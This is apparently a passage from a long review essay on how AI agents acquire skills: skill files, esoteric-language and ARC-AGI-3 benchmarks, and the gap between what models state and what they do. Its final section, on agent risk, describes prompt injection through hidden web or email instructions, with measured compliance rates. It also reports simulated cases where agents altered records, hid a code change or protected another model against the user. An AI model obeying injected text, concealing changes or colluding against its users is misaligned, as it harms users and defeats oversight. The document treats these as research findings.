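Jiang and colleagues also tried to find out why skill files help. They assembled 528 sets of three runs at the same task: one with no added text, one with cleaned-up logs and one with a skill file made from the same logs. A language model read the instructions, the skill file, the outcomes and the beginning and end of each log, then chose a label for how the text had affected the run. "Procedural anchoring" means the text gave the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. "Knowledge injection" means it supplied concrete knowledge the agent had lacked. The other labels cover warnings about pitfalls and texts that had no real effect or misled the agent.

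The model labelled 65.7% of the skill-file runs as procedural anchoring and 4.5% as knowledge injection. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the files steady the agent's actions and seldom fill gaps in its knowledge.

Agents succeeded in 61.9% of the runs with a skill file and 59.1% of the runs without any text, a gain of 2.8 points that could be chance. (The gain is so small partly because these sets include the files made from failed runs.) So most of the runs labeled as steadied by the file would probably have succeeded anyway. The label means that the agent followed the file's procedure, whether or not it needed to.

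The labels also overlap. The flood file's distribution, for example, is both a fact that the agents apparently failed to recall or see as relevant and a step in a procedure. People checked the study's other classification, of types of success and failure, but not these two percentages. Because the files came from the agents' own earlier runs, they could contain little that the agents had no way of finding out. Files written by experts might produce a very different split.

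The changes in how runs failed are more informative, although a language model assigned these labels too.

| Type of failure | No text (%) | Skill file (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the environment | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Wrong output format | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Faulty algorithm or logic | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Checking the work without running it | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Misapplying or ignoring guidance | 0.8 | 10.0 |

Setup failures nearly disappeared, and formatting errors fell by more than half. A working sequence of installation commands is easy to write down and works the same way every time. Agents made almost as many logic errors as before and were nearly as likely to skip a real test of their work. They also failed in a new way, by following the file mechanically where it didn't apply or not following relevant instructions.

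### Finding the right file

In most of these experiments, the researchers had already picked out the right files, but an agent in a company may have to choose from hundreds. Jiang and colleagues tested this on SkillsBench tasks by mixing the right files with others, for a total of 5 to 100.

When agents only had to name the files they would use, about 70% of their choices were correct with 5 files available and 64% with 100. They were far less selective while working on the task. With 100 files available, they usually opened a right one, but they opened so many others that only 3.3% of the files they opened were right. Similar files caused the most confusion. A search program that compared descriptions put a right file first 84% of the time among 100 randomly chosen files, but only 53% of the time among 100 similar ones.

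The agents' success rate stayed between about 35% and 42% however many files there were. Jiang and colleagues infer that an agent doesn't need to find exactly the right file, since a related one may help too. But the files may not have helped much in any of these conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI succeeded 36% to 39% of the time in this study. In SkillsBench's own trials, the same combination scored 36.0% with no file and 60.8% with only the right ones. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the smallest collections in this one held at most four irrelevant files, so the comparison suggests that even a few can remove most of the benefit.

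How often an agent opens its skill files is a poor measure of how much they help it. Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 referred to skill files far more often in Codex than in another harness, OpenHands, but its scores were almost equal, at 62.6% and 62.2%.

### Does the text convey the skill?

When a skill file raises an agent's success rate from 2% to 69%, the agent may already have had the skill it seems to have gained, and the file may have supplied only instructions on where and how to use it.

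The first reading has some support. CL-bench's tasks are nearly impossible without the texts, and agents went from no successes on the hedge-fund task to a majority when given the file. But in these cases the agent could already do everything the file asked of it. Agents that failed the flood task knew how to write Python, read a data file and fit a curve, but not which distribution to choose. This matches Pavese's account, on which instructions are enough when they break a task into steps that the reader can already carry out.

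The weakest model in SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least from the file, going from 16.0% to 20.1%. If the file itself contained the skill, even a weak model should have gained a lot, so a very weak model may be unable to use it. Ability isn't the only factor, since GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 only 8.4, perhaps because a strong model may need the file less.

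Skill as defined here also includes handling unfamiliar cases and recovering from mistakes, and the files helped little with either. In Jiang and colleagues' study, logic errors hardly fell, and misapplied guidance became one of the most common failures. On MacAgentBench, the test on Apple computers described earlier, skill files gave no advantage on tasks that had no ready-made procedure.

The second reading therefore explains more of the evidence, at least for the kinds of text that researchers have tested. But skill files can contain more than descriptions. Some files for the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains included a finished script with suitable settings. An agent that runs such a script succeeds partly because someone else has already done the difficult part, which the agent may not be able to do itself.

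## Learning by trial in an unfamiliar environment

An agent that can run commands can try something, see the result and try again, so it isn't limited to what a manual or a ready-made script contains. Researchers have tested how well this works for a model whose training is finished, using programming languages that hardly anyone uses and games without instructions. In both, the best agents of 2026 solved nearly everything under favourable conditions but did much worse without access to their tools or their own earlier reasoning.

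### Programming from a manual alone

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on five esoteric languages, invented as puzzles or jokes rather than for practical work. Brainfuck has only eight commands. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. Models have had few examples of these languages to learn from. In May 2026, about 685,000 GitHub projects were tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare.

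The benchmark has 80 short problems, such as adding two integers or sorting a list. The model receives a manual for the language and a description of the problem, and its program must pass six tests.

The programming language Brainfuck illustrates the difficulty. A program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, and `+` and `-` raise or lower the current cell's number by one. A comma reads one character of input and a full stop prints one. The commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero. Characters are stored as codes, so the digit 5 is stored as 53 and a space as 32.

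One model's first attempt at adding two integers was `,>,[<+>-]<.`. The input in one test is "5 7", and the program should print "12".

| Commands | What happens | Cell 0 | Cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads the character "5" | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | Adds 1 to cell 0, takes 1 from cell 1 | 54 | 31 |
| `[<+>-]`, after 32 passes | Cell 1 is zero, so the loop ends | 85 | 0 |
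| `<.` | Moves left and prints character 85, "U" | 85 | 0 |

The loop adds correctly, but it adds the code for the digit 5 to the code for a space. Following the commands gives U, though Sharma and Chopra report a different character. A working program has to skip the space, turn character codes into numbers and turn the sum back into digits. Other tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25, so the program also has to handle minus signs and numbers too large for one cell.

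GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the five models tested solved between 0% and 11.2%, depending on the model, the language and the kind of help. Every problem they solved was in the easiest quarter. Giving GPT-5.4 eight tries instead of one raised its average only from 1.5% to 2.5%, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the low scores.

Adding three worked examples to the manual raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. This figure may be unreliable, because an appendix lists the Brainfuck examples under the titles of three of the test problems. GPT-5.4 solved only two Brainfuck problems with the examples in its prompt, so if the appendix is right, it failed to copy at least one answer it had been given.

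The models failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter (the program that runs the code) could read most of GPT-5.4's failed programs, but those programs crashed or printed the wrong thing. In Whitespace, no model wrote a program that the interpreter could read. The models kept including visible characters, even when the prompt told them not to.

The manuals did contain enough information. One of the researchers used them to write solutions to most of the problems from scratch. But the researcher could run each attempt in the interpreter, whereas the models in these trials had to get the program right without running anything.

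### The same problems with a workspace

Three months later, for *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six programming agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session. It could create files, run programs in the interpreter as often as it liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. Each submission returned the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves.

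Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved. In the "five rounds" column, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results.

| Language | Manual | Manual and three examples | Manual and five rounds | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 100 |
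| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 100 |

With a workspace, the agents' average scores were 99.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. Chance explains little of this spread, since repeating the sessions changed each agent's result in a language by at most two problems. Yet all six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so a score on familiar kinds of programming is a poor guide to how well an agent will cope with an unfamiliar language.

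Opus's work on Brainfuck shows how the best agents approached the problems. Opus wrote the first three programs by hand. Its hand-written program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 characters long and failed. Opus then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests.

Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. Opus's Python code named the Brainfuck cells, tracked which cell the program was on, and stored numbers as rows of decimal digits so they could exceed 255. Opus saved this code as a library and reused it on later problems. In a separate session with looser rules, it found the least common multiple of two numbers using parts it had written for greatest common divisors and multiplication. The instructions did not suggest this approach.

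The researchers banned the method to find out how much it mattered. GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell a lot. The agents didn't need to use Python. They both did about as well when they had to write their generators in JavaScript, and only Opus did noticeably worse in Rust. The ban also took away the agents' terminal, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running test scripts.

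The evidence on Whitespace is less clear. Sharma and colleagues write in their online summary that agents solved Whitespace problems without a generator and that the ban barely affected them. But according to an appendix to the paper, before Opus attempted the first Whitespace problem, it wrote a program that turns named commands into invisible characters.

Feedback alone can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better with a workspace. In the earlier study's five-round trials, the model saw every test's input, the correct output and its own program's output, which is more than the hidden tests revealed in the later study. But in those trials it had only five revisions, couldn't choose its own inputs or save anything for the next problem, and had to reply with a finished program in the target language.

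Banning generators helps to separate these differences. GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems with five rounds of feedback, 29 in a workspace without generators, and 79 in a workspace with them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and software, but it suggests that generators account for about two-thirds of the improvement from 5 to 79.

### Advice and working code

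Weaker agents might not think of writing a generator, or they might be unable to write one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them help based on what the strong agents had done. In one version, the agents received about two pages of advice. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler (a program that translates code from one language to another), store numbers as decimal digits, test negative and very large inputs, and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In the other, they received similar advice and some general-purpose helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

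| Language and agent | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck: GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98: GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference, even though it was specific and came from a successful agent. With the helper code, Sonnet solved 64 Brainfuck problems, as many as Opus. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a library for Brainfuck arithmetic but couldn't build a reliable one from a description. According to Sharma and colleagues, weaker agents seldom rejected the advice. They wrote generators, but the generators produced faulty code, or the agents neglected unusual inputs or went back to patching the output by hand.

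This resembles the case of Ryle's chess player, but the helper code is a better explanation that also does part of the work, such as decimal arithmetic and printing, much as finished scripts do in some skill files. The helper code still wasn't enough for Haiku.

The Befunge-98 result is harder to interpret. Helper code raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 11 to 64, but the only helper code for that language was a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run unlimited tests in the official interpreter. Perhaps a simulator that the model could read and change helped it see where a program went wrong.

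More chances to experiment also helped only some agents. When the researchers raised the limit on interpreter runs per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved on both languages and Sonnet improved on Befunge-98. Haiku solved about as few problems with unlimited runs as with three.

### Did the agents learn the language?

GPT-5.4 solved almost every Brainfuck problem but could not write most of the programs by hand, so one could say it worked around the language instead of learning it. The drop from 79 problems to 29 supports this view. The agents already knew Python very well and turned the task into a familiar one.

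But a generator works only if its author understands the target language. In Brainfuck, moving a number to another cell erases the original. To copy it, the generator has to produce code that moves the number into two cells at once and then moves one copy back. The agents' instructions listed this pattern and a few others, but the agents had to combine such patterns into thousands of characters that worked together. People also rely on compilers, and a Python programmer can program a computer without writing the processor's own instructions, but these agents had to write the compiler themselves.

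The agents therefore seem to have learned the language's rules well enough to translate into it, but not well enough to write long programs in it directly. By the definition used here, GPT-5.4 had the skill of producing working Brainfuck programs as long as it had a terminal and could use a language it knew. An employer with an unusual in-house programming language would probably not mind whether the agent wrote its programs directly or by translation. But translation doesn't help where the agent can only tap on a screen.

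What Opus learned about Brainfuck during the session existed only in its context and the library it had saved. The models had also probably seen some of these languages before. Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, and they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to the models. Brainfuck is famous among programmers, and generating code with another program is an old, widely documented technique. The agents may therefore have relied more on recall than on trial and error.

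### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, describes games in which players can rely less on what they already know. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the option to click on a square, but isn't told what these do or what the goal is. The easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine several rules. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing video games. They keep 110 of the 135 games private.

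Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all.

An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent needs to finish the level and h is roughly the median number used by the people who finished it. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets a quarter of the points, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that takes fewer actions than people can earn slightly more than full marks, up to a limit.

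Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose people need 20 actions for each level. An agent completes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, then fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%. It finished four of the five levels, so a low score doesn't always mean that an agent understood little.

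### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the same kind of test and 99.9% in a different harness. The table lists scores in percent. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the scores for the two July models come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

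| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

These models reason at length before they choose an action. In the standard harness, Astra's hidden reasoning is lost after each action, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its reply. The other harness keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize also found that the second harness made Astra about 3.7 times as fast and halved the tokens it used on games it solved with both harnesses.

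In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with reasoning switched off. The difference suggests that Astra had more trouble remembering what it had learned than learning it. An agent that remembers a game's rules doesn't need a lot of reasoning to work them out again after every move.

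This makes it unclear which score should count. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test of GPT-5.6 Sol itself and argued that the standard harness had put its model at a disadvantage. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark would be unfair, but that settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Even in the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.2% to 62.7% in about six months.

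With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The designers had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency for longer, because they thought even an AI system that could finish a game would have to explore much more than a person.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so Astra could think for any length of time between them. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for completing it. An agent that learns from few actions is most valuable where actions are slow or risky, and a lot of thinking may often be justified in those settings.

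In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game, in which one line could record the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a path, then added one for combat, one for predicting the guards' patrols and one for checking its predictions against what happened. Opus worked in much the same way on Brainfuck, where a failed attempt led it to build a tool that it then used on harder problems.

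### Fast learning or familiar puzzles

A low action count can mean that an agent learns quickly or that it already knew most of what it needed, and the score doesn't show which. Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since its release, and they could train a model by reinforcement learning on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones.

The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which models had to work out patterns in coloured grids. When Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of these tasks, its reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. The model had probably seen a lot of that benchmark's data in training.

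The best evidence on ARC-AGI-3 comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%.

In one Witness puzzle, built from common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made its first move, so it can't have learned them by trial. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of game, but Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Witness and ARC-AGI-3 also use different scoring, and ARC-AGI-3's squared score can exaggerate an improvement. For example, a model's score rises from 11% to 100% when it goes from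 taking three times as many actions as people to taking the same number.

Witness is therefore some evidence that part of Opus 5's gain was specific to the format. It is weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and wasn't in the reported results. Familiarity with the genre would also have to be very broad to produce a score of 99.9% on games chosen to differ from the public ones. Even so, a model with broad experience of small puzzle games could learn a new one quickly and still be slow to learn something else.

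ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are small and have fixed goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is more complicated and less predictable. Astra did far worse than people on OS-Omni's iPhone tasks, for example. But OS-Omni's harness also kept little of the model's earlier work, so some of those failures may have had the same cause as Astra's lower score in the standard ARC harness.

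## When a model states the right move and makes another

An agent that taps the wrong control on a phone may have misread the screen, or read it correctly and chosen badly, and its score is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers question a model about a situation and compare its answers with the move it makes there. They call the difference the knowing-doing gap. It is large in some small or fast models and much smaller in the most recent reasoning model tested this way.

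Language models playing games have been able to describe a task or the consequences of their moves, but haven't acted accordingly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, credit this observation to two 2024 games benchmarks, BALROG and one other. The games were too complex to measure how often this happened, so Schmied and colleagues chose a much simpler task.

### Pressing buttons for rewards

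The task is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A model chooses among several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average. The model isn't told the averages, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can in 50 presses. Pressing the best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried button might give more.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each button a value and presses the button with the highest:

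UCB = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. An untried button has n = 0 and an infinite value, so the rule selects every button once before it repeats any.

In one example, the model had pressed blue 4 times, for an average of 0.49, and green 7 times, for an average of 0.79. Blue's value is 0.49 + √(2 ln 11 / 4), or 1.58, and green's is 0.79 + √(2 ln 11 / 7), or 1.62. Green's lead is small because the formula adds more for blue, which was pressed fewer times. But the model hadn't tried some of the other buttons, so the rule requires pressing one of those.

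The model, Gemma2 27B (27 billion parameters), wrote out the formula, got some of the arithmetic wrong, and correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite value. But it then pressed green instead of an untried button, explaining that "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try".

Over 64 games, Gemma2's calculations identified the correct button in 89% of cases (the paper also gives 87%, and its table adds up to 90%). In those cases, it pressed the correct button only 24% of the time, the best of the buttons it had already tried 64% of the time, and some other button 12% of the time.

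By the researchers' definitions, pressing the best of the tried buttons is an error only while some button remains untried, so most of the gap comes from one mistake, which a model that never tries the last few buttons repeats on every press. The 64% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would ignore its own calculations in other tasks. Schmied and colleagues tried stronger wording and hints that an infinite value always wins, but the results were similar.

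With ten buttons and no instruction to use UCB, Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of them, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. When the software made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, instead tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its record, even if that button gave low rewards.

Schmied and colleagues then gave the two smaller versions practice through reinforcement learning. The share of buttons that the smallest version tried rose by 12 percentage points. That version's average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Results for the 9-billion-parameter version were mixed, and in one setting it did better without the practice.

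The researchers conclude that practice narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They saw the gains from practice in the smaller models, but measured the gap in the 27B model because the smaller ones struggled with the calculations. Demonstrations worked better than practice in this study. After fine-tuning on records of the UCB rule in use, the smallest model did about as well as the rule.

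### Failures that don't reveal what the model knew

Many failures that look like a knowing-doing gap have other possible causes. In *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), models played ten video games from the 1990s, given the controls, the goal and images of the screen. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48% completion across the games, because each reached only one checkpoint, the first in *Kirby's Dream Land*.

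The models were often so slow that the game had changed by the time they chose a move, and the move no longer fitted. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version that pauses while the model works, and the best score was 1.6%. Reaching the same checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* would give that score if it were averaged over three games instead of ten, so the pause may not have helped at all. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, but the scores don't show how much of the failure came from misreading the screen and how much from choosing bad moves.

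*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes everything in text, so models don't need to see. In one task, an agent must clear a mug, a 50 kg spool of cable and a coffee stain from a workbench. The instruction leaves out that the spool is too heavy for one agent and that the stain needs a cloth. Weaker models tried to lift the spool alone, tried again after an error message, and then declared the task done.

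Wang and colleagues report that the 12 larger models completed 85% to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but 29% to 53% when whether the action was possible depended on something the instruction left out (see table).

| Kind of task | Example | Range | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Put a named cup on a named table | 85.2–96.6 | 95.3 |
| Finding a tool | Clean the table | 56.4–89.9 | 89.9 |
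| Comparing properties | Move the heaviest cup | 41.9–77.8 | 55.7 |
| Noticing that a job needs two | Move a heavy table | 63.0–92.5 | 91.0 |
| Tools and teamwork together | Repair a television with a partner | 28.6–53.0 | 53.0 |

The 29% to 53% figures come only from the last row. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed an unmentioned need for a tool or a partner nearly as well as it followed a direct command, so hidden conditions alone don't explain the drop. The scores also don't show whether a model that failed had noticed what was missing.

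### Facts right, action wrong

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested knowledge and action separately in 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, and in GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. The 19,663 situations came from simulated households, text games, customer service, websites and programming. In each, a system chose the next action and answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

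The six most accurate systems had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the situations where they chose the wrong action. Li and colleagues stress that this share grows as systems become more accurate, but some of that growth is expected because more accurate systems get all the facts right more often. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would come with all the facts right even if the facts had no bearing on its choices. Comparing error rates is more useful. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong action in 10.5% of situations where it had every fact right and in 29.9% of those where it had at least one wrong.

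Some of the actions marked wrong were as good as the official answer. Among those the model chose when it had all the facts right, this was true of 34% in the household simulator, and of 64% and 96% in the two text games.

The factual questions may also have missed something that the choice depended on. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct choice. Each has four rules in a fixed order, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or a default action if none does. A log of events establishes the four facts needed to check the rules, along with four irrelevant ones. The table shows how often some of the systems chose correctly, in percent.

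| System | Facts without the log | Log | Log and the system's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 100 | 79.1 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4 | 79.7 | 95.5 |
| SimpleJev-27B | 100 | 55.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 92.8 | 93.1 |

JEV, a commercial fast model, could find the facts in the log and apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Adding its own earlier answers to the log fixed most of the failures. When ordinary code applied the rules to those answers, the result was right 99.6% of the time. Another fast system, Gemma-4-31B, chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the log alone.

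GPT-6.1 Sol's errors had a different cause. It got all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. In most of the other 60, it misread the log, and adding its own answers just repeated those misreadings.

### Moves in a small maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They asked it questions about the maze and trained small programs to decode its position from its internal activity. They also used the model's moves to infer a value, g, for each state of the maze.

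The gap is the highest expected g that any move could reach minus the expected g of the model's move, with both expectations taken over the positions the decoder considers possible. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. However, the decoder found the model's exact position less often after the model had reasoned (13% of the time instead of 35%). Reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the available information without making that information more precise.

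These figures depend on the inferred values, which predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning and 29% before it. The 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, so the 0.47 is particularly uncertain.

Other evidence doesn't rely on inferred values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. Its preference changed from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases its answers to six questions about the maze stayed correct.

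Okcu and colleagues could change the move a model preferred by adding to its reasoning one sentence that called another move correct. This always worked when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. A single wrong sentence in a model's own reasoning might therefore outweigh facts that it can report correctly, though Okcu and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of each failure.

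### Comparing the explanations

Greedy choice explains the button experiment well, because the problem nearly disappears when the software forces the model to explore. It doesn't explain errors in applying an ordered list of rules, where there is nothing to explore.

The best explanation for those errors is that JEV failed to combine facts it knew, since collecting the facts in one place restored its accuracy. Irrelevant facts also distracted it. In 103 of its 251 errors, JEV acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Distraction mattered more for Clef, another fast system, and removing the irrelevant facts raised its accuracy by 33 points.

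Models can lose track of state in longer tasks. In the household simulator, JEV's accuracy in situations that still required searching fell from 72% to 48% once the log passed seven steps. The hard part appears to be keeping track of which places the agent has already searched. More information doesn't always help. Giving GroundAct's models a complete map raised success by up to 27.6 points on tasks that needed a tool, but lowered it by up to 22.9 points on tasks that needed an unmentioned partner.

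JEV also had trouble planning. Giving it the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, raised its accuracy on household tasks by 16 points, while giving it a list of relevant facts added only 5.

Weak perception can't explain the gaps in the text-based studies, but it may explain many failures on real screens. VideoGameBench is the only study here that used images, and it didn't test what the models had seen.

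Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. Gpt-oss-20b is small, Gemma2 dates from 2024, and the models in VideoGameBench date from early 2025 or before. Most of the systems Li and colleagues tested are new but built for speed. GPT-6.1 Sol comes closest to the strongest current models, with a ShellBench score almost equal to GPT-6 Astra's. None of these studies measured the gap in Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

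### Did the models know what to do?

One objection is that the models had no knowledge to ignore. As Ryle's chess player illustrates, stating a rule isn't evidence of knowing when it applies. The objection has force in Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, which changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but switched to the required action in only 22% to 57% of 83 cases. They may have read the field correctly without grasping what the policy now required.

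The objection is weaker against the button experiment, because Gemma2 used the UCB formula as well as reciting it. It had already written that the rule is to press the button with the highest value, and it worked out that the untried buttons had the highest value, so it only had to name one of them. JEV, too, could tell when each rule applied, since it made no errors when it had the facts without the log.

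Another reason for caution is that a direct question may lead a model to work out something it doesn't work out when choosing an action, as Okcu and colleagues acknowledge about their own questions. Its answer would then be correct, but the information would have played no part in the choice. In that case, a harness could help by asking the questions first and putting the answers in the prompt, as Li and colleagues did with their constructed rules. But on their more natural situations, this raised most fast systems' scores by only two to five points, and GPT-6.1 Sol's by less than half a point.

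## What growing skill means for the risk of AI systems acting in the world

A model that can explain how intruders get into a company's network, but fails whenever it tries to break in, is less dangerous than one that can do both. This gap between what a model can explain and what it can do offers some protection against people who want to use a model to do harm, but very little against an agent's own mistakes. Tests from 2026 suggest that the protection is shrinking.

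### From describing to acting

The argument that agents are riskier than systems that only answer questions has four steps.

1. A harmful plan on a screen does nothing until someone carries it out, and that person needs the will, the time and the skill.
2. The person can also catch errors. Someone about to type a command may notice that it would delete the wrong folder.
3. An agent with a terminal or a browser carries out the steps itself, sometimes hundreds of them before it next reports to anyone.
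4. Harm can therefore happen although nobody involved has the skill to cause it, or although nobody wants it.

An employer can weaken step 3 by requiring approval before every payment or deletion. But an agent that asks about every command saves little work, so employers have a reason to require fewer approvals as agents improve.

A model that acts can do damage if it misunderstands its instructions, faces conflicting incentives, or follows a malicious user, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. An agent in OS-Omni's simulated bank made a simple mistake and sent the same transfer twice. Misuse can come from the agent's own user or from a stranger who hides instructions in a web page or an email, which security researchers call prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tried up to 15 prompt injection attacks per test. Google's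 Gemini 4 Argon followed the hidden instructions 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

An agent may also pursue something nobody asked for. Anthropic has studied simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or tried to protect another model against the user's instructions. Researchers set up these cases to find out what such failures look like, so the cases are evidence that the failures can happen but don't measure how often they do.

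More skill should reduce an agent's mistakes on any given job. It also makes the agent more useful to a criminal, and it lets an agent with the wrong aim do more damage.

### How much safety the gap provides

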